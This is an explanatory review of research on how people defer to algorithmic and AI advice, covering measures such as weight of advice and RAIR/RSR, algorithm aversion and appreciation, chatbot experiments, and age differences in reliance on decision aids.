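# Age, expertise and generation as predictors of deference to algorithmic advice

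## What does it mean to defer to an algorithm, and how is it measured?

Deference to algorithmic advice means changing a judgement or decision towards a recommendation because it came from an algorithm. The algorithm may be a simple scoring formula or an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the person may be a doctor, a judge or somebody choosing a film. People differ a good deal in how far they follow such advice, and researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have tried to explain the differences by age, professional expertise, knowledge of AI and generation. Their findings matter wherever an organisation relies on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes.

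Suppose a loan officer reads an application and estimates a 40% chance of default. She then opens the bank's scoring program, which gives 80%. After rereading the file, she enters 52%. She has moved towards the program, but it is harder to tell whether she moved far enough, or whether she would have moved as far for a colleague who had said 80%.

Reliance is the observable use a person makes of advice. Deference is narrower, since it requires the person to change her judgment because of the advice's source. Suppose a program's printout reminds a loan officer of a second mortgage she had overlooked, and she revises her estimate. She is not deferring to the program, because the same reminder from anyone would have changed her mind. To isolate the effect of the source, experimenters show two groups identical advice, telling one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from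 an algorithm. Giving the advice less weight when it is attributed to an algorithm is called algorithm aversion, a term that also covers rejecting an algorithm one knows to be better. Giving it more weight is called algorithm appreciation.

Philosophers disagree about what deferring ought to involve. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two positions. On the preemptionist view, the output of a reliable system should replace the person's own reasons, because if the system is more accurate on average, mixing the person's evidence into its verdict only lowers accuracy. On the total evidence view, which Lange defends, the output is a weighty reason that the person adds to the others. The officer who enters 52 seems to follow the total evidence view. If she had entered 80, the number alone would not show whether she was a preemptionist or had weighed everything and found the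 program convincing.

### The judge-advisor task

Most experiments reproduce the loan officer's situation. In a judge-advisor task a participant makes an estimate, sees advice and may then revise the estimate. Psychologists developed the design to study advice between people, and AI researchers took it over. It yields a simple measure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

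For the loan officer, the weight is (52 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 12 / 40 = 0.3, meaning she moved 30% of the way to the program's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully. Averages in experiments usually fall around 0.3 to 0.5.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, small changes in the final estimate shift the weight a lot. An officer who starts at 78, sees advice of 80 and ends at 80 scores a full 1 for moving two points. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it, so researchers usually trim the extremes. An average can also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.3 might describe ten officers who each moved 30% of the way to the advice, or three who adopted it fully and seven who ignored it.

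The formula's largest gap is that it leaves out the correct answer. The officer's weight of advice is 0.3 whether or not moving to 52 improved her estimate. The move improved it if 75 in 100 borrowers of this kind default, and made it slightly worse if 45 in 100 do.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a bank should make a loan or a surgeon should operate. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used a typical yes-or-no task with 348 people from a crowdsourcing platform. Participants read a short profile and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would want a second date. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, read the prediction of one or more AI models with a short explanation, and answered again. The researchers chose models that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

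Researchers prefer to measure reliance on an AI by the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The agreement fraction, which is how often the person's final answer matches the AI's, is a bad measure of reliance because two parties who look at the same case will often agree anyway. In a pre-test for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of the ten students changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, so the main experiment showed advice only when it contradicted the participant.

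A study of 223 German dermatologists illustrates how much the two measures can differ. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked each doctor to rate 24 skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, before and after seeing an AI's rating. The doctor's final rating and the AI's were both right or both wrong in 67% of the 5,352 judgements. But in the 1,953 cases where only one of the two was right at first, the doctors switched to the AI's answer only 11% of the time.

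The switch fraction still lumps good switches with bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed splitting it into two measures that many later studies have adopted:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person ended up right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person stayed right.

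RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user of advice would score 1 on each. A RAIR below 1 shows under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. An RSR below 1 shows over-reliance, which means following incorrect advice. Some writers instead define these terms by the overall share of advice followed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define over-reliance as following a larger share of recommendations than the share that is correct. The case-by-case meaning is more useful for comparing people, since someone can follow the right share of recommendations and still follow the wrong ones.

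### How much advice, and which advice

Suppose two branches of the bank each handle 100 applications on which the officer and the program disagree. The program is right in 60 of them and the officer in 40. (The numbers are invented.)

| | North branch | South branch |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed, of 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong advice followed, of 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Total followed | 50 | 50 |
| RAIR | 75% | 50% |
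| RSR | 88% | 50% |
| Final decisions that are right | 80 | 50 |

Both branches turned down 50 recommendations, so they were equally deferential in total, but the north branch was better at rejecting wrong advice. Of the recommendations it turned down, 35 were wrong, compared with 20 for the south branch. The south branch could have got its result by tossing a coin for each application. Since most of the advice was right, most of the recommendations rejected at random would be right too.

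How much advice people follow is thus separate from their discrimination, meaning their ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how much accuracy can vary when the amount of advice followed stays the same. Suppose an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. If the person follows exactly the right ones, the final accuracy is 100%. If all three of the person's overrides reject correct recommendations, it is 40%. Someone who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones can expect 58%, which is below the 70% the AI would achieve alone.

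Real people seem to sit closer to the coin than one would like. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on matters from skin cancer to deepfakes. Among people who disagreed with the AI, 34% adopted its answer when it was right, and 20% did so when it was wrong. To separate the two quantities the researchers borrow signal detection theory, a method for describing how well an observer picks out a signal from noise. Call the share of right advice followed H and the share of wrong advice followed F. Then

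d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The value d′ measures discrimination and is 0 for someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong. The value c measures general reluctance: above 0 the person leans towards rejecting advice, below 0 towards accepting it. The pooled figures of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were hard to budge, and only somewhat harder to budge when the AI was wrong.

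The same arithmetic changes how some published results look.

| Setting | Right advice followed (RAIR) | Wrong advice followed (1 − RSR) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pooled datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Fake hotel reviews, plain advice | 30% | 28% | 0.04 |
| Fake hotel reviews, advice with explanations | 39% | 31% | 0.23 |
| Skin lesions, dermatologists | 10% | 14% | −0.22 |

In the experiment that introduced RAIR and RSR, Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with or without highlighted words to explain the AI's verdict. With plain advice, participants rejected 72% of wrong advice (their RSR), but they also rejected 70% of right advice. The researchers took the RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, which seems too generous. A high RSR can come from stubbornness alone, so it has to be read alongside RAIR.

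The dermatologists' results look even worse, with an RSR of 86% and a RAIR of only 10%, partly because of the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong. A doctor at 70 on a malignant lesion had to drop only ten points to lose a right answer, whereas a doctor at 30 had to go above 60 to gain one. The negative d′ is therefore probably an artefact. The doctors' reluctance to follow the AI is harder to explain by the scoring, because the AI was right on 19 of the 24 lesions. A doctor who always copied it would have scored 79%, compared with the 65% that the doctors scored with its help.

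How much people defer to an AI can matter a great deal for accuracy, sometimes more than how well they distinguish its good advice from its bad. In one of the pooled datasets, the AI spotted fake reviews 87% of the time and people 51%, so following it more would have helped almost everyone. If the AI is better on average and a person can see no pattern in its errors, the best policy is to always follow it. But a person who does so provides no check on those errors.

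When people and the algorithm are more evenly matched, discrimination (telling which advice to follow) tends to matter more than how often people follow the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. It splits the shortfall into the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. One experiment it reanalyses used questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their results very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

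An intervention can also raise a score without improving discrimination between right and wrong advice. In the experiments in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format. People given explanations followed the AI more, but they overrode wrong advice no more often (38% of the time, against 40% without explanations). The researchers warn against reading the gain as better discernment. Comparisons between groups need the same caution, because older and younger doctors, for example, may reach the same accuracy through different mixes of followed and rejected advice.

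According to Lange, a user should by default follow a system with a proven advantage, but hold back when the question falls outside the domain where the system has been validated, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. A loan officer who knows that the applicant's employer closed this morning has such a reason, but one who feels only a vague unease does not.

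### Trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, so asking people whether they trust AI cannot replace observing their decisions across dozens of cases, even though it is much easier. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust her bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still her best option. A person can also trust an adviser in general and reject a particular piece of advice. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect whether people act on their trust.

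The correlations bear this out. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how far they relied on an AI correlated with how often they followed it at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Among the dermatologists, stated trust accounted for 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice. (The paper gives figures above 20% for RAIR and RSR, but its own test statistics imply roughly 6% and 4%.)

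A worse defect of questionnaires, for this report, is that they cannot show who would notice a mistake. The dermatologists who reported more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they followed more of the right advice and more of the wrong advice. If one generation reports more trust in AI than another, that may therefore be weak evidence that it will follow more advice. A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old may also mean different things by "4 out of 5".

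### Age, year of birth, seniority and skill

Claims about "older professionals" usually mix age, generation, seniority and skill. Age may affect deference through changes in memory, speed or confidence. Generation depends on year of birth and shapes a person's early experience of computers. A single survey cannot separate the effects of age and generation, because age is the current year minus the year of birth. Seniority is time in the job, and skill is how well the person makes the judgement without help. A loan officer of 58 who joined the bank at 55 is old but junior, and assessing her skill requires checking her decisions against what borrowers did.

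Seniority is a doubtful proxy for skill. The dermatologists in the German study had between 0 and 50 years of experience, but without the AI, those with up to five years judged 63.5% of the lesions correctly and those with more than five years 64.1%. A difference in skill at this task is therefore unlikely to explain any difference in reliance between the two groups. Berger and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping people by their accuracy without AI. Few studies of professionals do this, and many studies of reliance include no professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices.

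Skill also makes the measures harder to interpret. RAIR counts only cases that the person first got wrong. Experts get the easy cases right, so their errors fall on difficult ones, where they may also struggle to recognize correct advice. A low RAIR among experts could therefore reflect either stubbornness or the difficulty of the cases counted.

### Advice and approval

In all these experiments, the AI recommends and the person decides. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) review only this advisory kind of AI. They distinguish it from systems that act on their own and from an intermediate kind that acts unless a human overseer overrides it.

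The difference affects what researchers can measure. If the bank replaces its scoring program with an AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of steps by itself, the agent gathers the payslips, checks the employer, drafts the offer and asks the officer to approve it. Researchers can't calculate weight of advice, RAIR or RSR, because she never forms her initial estimate of 40 or gives a first answer. They can still count how many bad actions she stops and how many good ones she blocks. But she has to judge a whole sequence of steps and may not have read the file, and if the agent proceeds unless she objects, she is counted as consenting even when she isn't paying attention.

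Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before they see the advice, and that those who have committed to a first answer may anchor on it. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked for a first answer. The design may therefore explain part of the reluctance to follow advice in judge-advisor tasks. There is little evidence on this. In one experiment on predicting rearrest, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, seeing the AI's prediction at once rather than after making their own made no clear difference to people's accuracy. A bank that wants its officers' independent opinion can ask for it before showing them the score. But if an agent has already drafted the offer, an officer would have to redo much of the work to form her own opinion.

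## Do people in general avoid algorithmic advice or prefer it?

We can only tell whether older people or experts defer unusually little to algorithms if we know how much people usually defer. Psychology experiments from 2015 found that people avoid algorithmic advice, which made "algorithm aversion" a standard term, while experiments from 2019 found that people prefer it, a preference known as "algorithm appreciation". These results are compatible because the experiments gave people different alternatives to the algorithm, and only some let people watch it make mistakes.

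### Seeing an algorithm err

Simple statistical formulas have predicted outcomes more accurately than human experts in most comparisons since the 1950s, yet people often still prefer the humans. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) suspected that people forgive a human's mistakes more readily than a machine's. In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates. The researchers had also built a statistical model to predict these ranks from the same facts.

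Three of the four groups first went through 15 practice applicants, while the fourth had no practice. One group saw the model's predictions and the true results, one made its own predictions and saw the true results, and one made its own predictions and saw both the model's predictions and the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

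A later study repeated the design online with 1,036 people, who ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. Two tutorials that reanalyze the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, report the counts.

| Practice round | Chose the model, admissions | Chose the model, airlines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
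| Own forecasts only | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Model's forecasts only | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Most people who had not seen the model make forecasts chose to rely on it. Those who had seen it mostly chose their own forecasts instead, which cost them money. In the admissions study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

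The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Seeing the model err lowered the share of participants who chose it by 40 percentage points in the admissions study but by only 14 in the airline study. Yet the model's advantage was much larger in the airline study, where its average error was about 4 ranks, against 8 for the participants. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the airline study to repeat a smaller one, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. According to *Replication report resources*, a teaching guide, Jung and Seiter repeated the airline study in 2021 and found an effect of similar size.

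Of the participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that varied the practice round, even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast, so their reluctance can't be explained by having seen themselves outperform it. In the fourth study, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

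Watching the model err reduced people's ratings of their confidence in it, while watching their own larger errors had no clear effect on their confidence in themselves, which may explain their choices. Participants had also expected far too much of the model. In the airline task, those without practice thought that it would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. (They expected 17 from themselves and managed 2.) In the admissions task, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average. People who saw 15 such forecasts could rightly conclude that success at business school is hard to predict, but not that they would do better themselves.

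### What the alternative is

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used judge-advisor tasks to compare identical advice under two labels. In the first task, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164), and could then revise their guess. Half read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and the other half read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged the estimates.

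People moved 45% of the way to the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when it was labelled as coming from people. They also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs (37% and 21%), and even when they predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another (38% and 26%). The researchers then asked 119 academics, most of them reached through a mailing list for decision research, to guess the result of the experiment about strangers. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

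The preference also appeared when people could compare two advisers, not just when they saw one. In a second experiment with the photograph, some participants had to choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm.

Preferring the algorithm's advice to a person's does not mean using it enough. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice came from one of those people, picked at random. For the best accuracy, one should move about half way to a single stranger's guess and nearly all the way to an average of 314. Participants moved 24% and 34%. They relied more on the algorithm and still fell further short of what it deserved. (National security professionals, in another experiment, gave little weight to either source.)

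Logg and colleagues' third experiment connects the two lines of research. It used the airline task without the practice round, and each of the 403 participants chose between the model's estimate and either their own or another participant's. Most people chose the model in both groups, but the preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate (66%) than when it was another participant's (88%).

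On the same task, about nine in ten people preferred the model to a stranger, and somewhat over half preferred it to themselves. Among people who had seen the model err, only 43% preferred it to themselves. These figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different experiments. The 66% of Logg and colleagues and the 54% of Dietvorst and colleagues come from almost identical conditions, and the 12-point gap shows how much such figures vary between samples.

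People's preference for their own judgment does not fully explain why they avoid algorithmic advice. In their last study, Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between the model and an earlier participant's forecasts. Seeing the model err still made people less likely to choose it, though they chose it more often than people in the first study, who decided between the model and their own forecasts.

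Logg and colleagues reconcile the findings in the same way, and note that other researchers have cited the 2015 experiments as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. The term "algorithm aversion" has also widened. Sunstein and Gaffe (2025), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe "softer" forms, such as preferring a human forecaster in the abstract, without clear evidence of who performs better. This is a much weaker claim than that people reject an algorithm they have just seen outperform a human.

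Like the 2015 participants, a bank's loan officer is choosing between a program's judgement and her own. She may not have seen the program err, because loans can take years to go bad and she never learns whether the applicants she turned down would have repaid. She can also depart from the program's score in individual cases, whereas those participants had to accept all the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), reports that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can "even slightly" modify them.

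### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 pool the results of many studies. Both measure preference by Cohen's d, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the spread of responses. Negative values mean people favour the human.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, pooled 440 effects from 172 studies with about 76,000 participants. The average effect was −0.21, a small aversion to AI. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of an AI would be lower than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 56% of the time. The effects varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to 0.78, so the average is of little use for predicting its result.

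Some of the variation depends on whether the human alternative was an expert. The average effect was −0.27 when it was and 0.01 when it was not. That fits the results of Logg and colleagues, whose human advisers were mostly other participants. Since 355 of the 440 effects involve experts, a good part of what researchers record as aversion to algorithms may be ordinary respect for doctors and other professionals. The average also varied with performance, from −0.53 where the AI was inferior to the human, to −0.23 where the two were equal, to −0.11 (not clearly different from zero) where the AI was superior.

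People may also resist algorithmic advice less than automation. Zehnle and colleagues find an average effect of −0.05 for systems they class as having limited autonomy, against −0.28 for systems with extensive autonomy. Four-fifths of the effects concern extensive autonomy, so the overall figure probably exaggerates resistance to a program that only makes recommendations.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, offer a theory of when the sign flips. They propose that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human at the task, and whether the task calls for treating the case as an individual one. On this view, people prefer AI only if they think it more capable and see no need for personal treatment. Pooling 442 effects from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants, they found an average of 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. The supplement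 to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the result down further. With eight outliers removed, the averages are:

| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

People predictably prefer AI where they think it does the job better. The top right cell is more informative, because people there think the AI is more capable and still want a human, but it rests on only 27 effects. The top left cell holds about a quarter of the effects, so the overall average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. It would have shown more appreciation if they had studied more airline forecasts and fewer medical consultations.

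The meta-analyses differ on robots. Qin and colleagues find stronger appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues find that robots get by far the worst reception, at −0.83, based on 13 effects. Subgroup findings in this literature, including those about groups of people, need some caution.

Resistance also seems to have declined. Zehnle and colleagues find averages of −0.47 for 2010 to 2014, −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the latest period, people's cognitive responses, as distinct from their feelings and behaviour, no longer favour humans (0.02). But the studies did not ask comparable people the same questions in each period, and changes in tasks, descriptions of AI or recruitment methods could account for part of the shift. The newest article in the collection dates from 2023, so the data provide little evidence about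 people who use chatbots every day.

For comparing groups of people, the more serious limits are what the studies measured and whom they measured. Only 67 of the 440 effects (15%) measure behaviour; the rest measure outcomes such as attitudes and intentions. Only 52 effects come from studies that paid participants according to their choices, and only 21 come from field settings. The separate comparisons in Zehnle and colleagues' data do not clearly support their conclusion that resistance shrinks as studies become more realistic. The average effect is −0.14 for behaviour and −0.23 for other outcomes, a difference that could be due to chance, and field studies show slightly more resistance than other studies. Qin and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. There is therefore no reliable correction for estimating how people use AI advice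 from their stated views of AI.

The evidence on people in general comes from fairly young adults, many of them recruited online, who mostly gave opinions. The average age in the samples that Zehnle and colleagues collected was about 34. They find no relation between a sample's mean age and its preference for humans, but samples that cluster in early adulthood cannot show what people of 70 do. Participants in the 2015 experiments averaged 21 to 24 in the laboratory and 33 or 34 online. Qin and colleagues did not test age as a factor. In the photograph experiment, Logg and colleagues found that older participants gave the algorithm's advice as much weight as younger ones (r = −0.05), but this result comes from only about 100 people, in a sample with a median age of 28.

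### Chatbots that give wrong answers

In the experiments on forecasts, the algorithm gave only a number. A chatbot answers in fluent sentences, with reasons, and people decide when to ask it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people treat such answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The quick answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

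Each problem came with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way. Participants could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems. People who had it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for people without it, though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

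Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time in the first experiment and 73% of the time across all three, excluding problems on which they did not open the chat. In the first experiment, they opened it on 53% of the problems where it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such problems (0.53 × 0.80). In the other 27% of cases across the three experiments, participants rejected the wrong answer and either solved the problem (20%) or still got it wrong (7%).

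Even the 42% overstates the damage. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they saw the chatbot's, so they cannot separate people who switched to its answer from people who would have given it anyway. People working alone got 54% of the problems wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, which is a serious drop but far smaller than 80.

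This also complicates Shaw and Nave's concept of "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every wrong answer followed as an instance, so a person who worked out "10 cents" alone and then asked the chatbot for confirmation would be counted as surrendering too. Participants who expected the chatbot to be good at short arithmetic puzzles were also making a sensible guess, since the experimenters had rigged its wrong answers. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), their business school's account of the research, accepts that deferring may be entirely rational where AI is more accurate.

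The third experiment shows that people can be more selective. About half of its 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The percentages cover only cases where the participant consulted the chatbot, and d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, is calculated from them.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | d′ |
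|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 88% | 80% | 0.31 |
| Bonus and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.22 |

The bonus and feedback made people reject far more wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. This may be partly because they worked harder. On a problem everyone had to solve without the chatbot, accuracy was 64% in the group with the bonus and feedback and 42% in the other group. Someone who has solved a problem can easily spot a wrong answer to it. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback had the larger effect.

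Feedback exposed the chatbot's errors, as the practice round had exposed the model's in 2015, but this time people who consulted the AI did not turn against its good advice. The difference may be due to the tasks, since people can check the answer to a puzzle by working it through but can't check a forecast of a student's success until years later. If they can't tell which forecasts are bad, they can only raise or lower their trust in the model as a whole.

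Shaw and Nave did not offer the same answers under a human label, so their results do not show that people prefer chatbots to human advisers. In their second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all. Some participants in that experiment had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

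Individual traits made a considerable difference. Among people who consulted a faulty chatbot, those one standard deviation higher in stated trust in AI had about 4.4 times the odds of adopting its answer instead of correcting it. Scoring one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, meaning enjoyment of effortful thinking, was associated with roughly half the odds. For fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the same difference was associated with odds almost two-thirds lower. The link with trust looks much stronger than the one among the German dermatologists, but participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have been describing what they had just done. Shaw and Nave did not test whether age made a difference, but list it as a question for future research.

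## Do older adults follow algorithmic advice more or less than younger adults?

In some experiments, older adults followed advice more than younger adults did, in some they followed it less, and in others the two groups did not differ. Much of this conflict probably comes from differences in the tasks, which range from counting coins to screening luggage. The older participants were usually 65 or over and the younger ones were often students, so the results are weak evidence of how colleagues aged 35 and 55 would differ.

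### Advice of any kind

Much of the evidence comes from judge-advisor tasks, in which the advice need not come from a machine. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 average weights from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way to the advice. The figure was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. There was no clear relation between the average age of a sample and how far its members moved their estimates.

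The finding about age is weaker than it sounds because the researchers compared samples, testing whether those with a higher average age also gave the advice more weight on average. This comparison can detect a steady trend across adulthood if the samples differ enough in age. It can't show whether older people within a sample behaved differently from younger ones, and it will miss a change that begins late in life if few samples are that old. Only one of the studies included a group aged about 65 and over.

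In that study, the students, whose average age was 19.5, gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, while the older participants, whose average age was 72, gave it 0.58. Spread evenly over the 52 years between them, the gap is about 0.3 percentage points a year. At that rate, two samples with average ages of 20 and 35 would differ by roughly 4 points, whereas the studies in the meta-analysis typically varied by about 12 points. A trend of that size would be easy to miss, and Bailey and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a change in old age.

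The exception was an experiment in *The weight of advice in older age* (Bailey, Ebner and colleagues, 2021), in which 57 people aged 18 to 37 and 56 people aged 62 to 84 estimated rental prices with advice from an expert and from a novice. The older participants moved further towards the advice, especially the novice's, and thought the novice's advice more valuable than the younger participants did. The researchers concluded that cognitive decline appears to make people worse at judging the quality of advice. But "expert" and "novice" are only clues to quality. Older people who pay little attention to these labels might still reject an absurd figure, and the experiment can't show whether they would because it only compared responses to the labels.

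Several of the same researchers later tried a simpler task with a wider range of ages. In *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, Leon, Weidemann and colleagues (2024) showed 156 Australians twelve pictures of jars and asked how many coins each held. They then showed the pictures again with a suggested number from an unnamed source. They had predicted that older people would rely on the suggestions more.

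| | Aged 19–38 | Aged 40–64 | Aged 65–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47 | 54 | 55 |
| Weight of advice | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Rated accuracy of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.20 | 2.82 |
| Confidence after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.11 | 2.69 |

The prediction failed. The oldest group moved one percentage point less than the youngest, and the spread within the groups implies that the true difference probably lies between 11 points less and 9 points more. That rules out a gap as large as the 15 points in the rental experiment, at least for guessing coins. (By the account of Leon and colleagues, the age difference in the rental experiment appeared only with the novice's advice, although the summary of the original paper mentions both advisers.)

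Older participants rated the coin advice as less accurate but followed it as much as other participants did. Leon and colleagues suggest that older people may therefore be more vulnerable to poor advice. That seems to go beyond their evidence, because the experiment tested only good advice, with every suggestion within 5% of the true number. The older participants were wrong to doubt it, and acting on their doubts would have made their estimates worse.

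### Alarms and decision aids

Two decades ago, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were comparing how different age groups used alarms and detection aids that made mistakes at a known rate. Using these aids is closer to overseeing an algorithm.

McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, had 45 young and 45 elderly adults screen X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had an aid that flagged 90% of the bags containing a target and 25% of the harmless ones (a d′ of about 2). The aid improved only the younger adults' ability to tell the two kinds of bag apart. The researchers inferred that older adults underused the aid, although both groups judged it equally reliable. That is plausible, but older adults might instead have followed much of the aid's advice and searched less carefully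 themselves, which could leave their performance unchanged. Whether the advice appeared before or after the image made little difference in either age group.

Other experiments found more reliance among older adults. *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016) describes a 2005 medication-management task in which Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa found that older adults depended on an imperfect decision aid more than younger adults did, though the researchers could not determine why.

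*Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) reports an experiment in which sixty people with an average age of 71 and sixty with an average age of 21 worked in an imaginary warehouse. They matched barcodes on incoming parcels while a computer system monitored trucks being loaded and signalled when one was full. The system was right 90% of the time for the first hour and 60% after that. The two age groups behaved very similarly, though here too the older adults tended to depend on the system more, both when it signalled and when it did not.

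Yet Mayer and colleagues also summarise a 2004 flight-simulator experiment by Johnson, in which older adults depended less than younger adults on an aid that was 80% reliable. In another 2004 experiment, summarised in *Automation in the Home* (Sanchez, Calcaterra and Tran, 2005), older and younger adults were equally likely to rely on automated status indicators.

Leidheiser's own experiment is the most useful of these for judging how well people check an aid, because it separates trials in which the aid was right from those in which it was wrong. Participants had to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a map while also watching for a radio call sign. A table of distances helped them, but in one trial in five it contained wrong figures. It listed either all nine pairs or a shortlist of three. The figures below are the shares of trials in which participants chose the right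 pair.

| | Younger (40 people) | Older (42 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs listed, table right | 63% | 62% |
| All pairs listed, table wrong | 40% | 39% |
| Shortlist, table right | 80% | 73% |
| Shortlist, table wrong | 44% | 44% |

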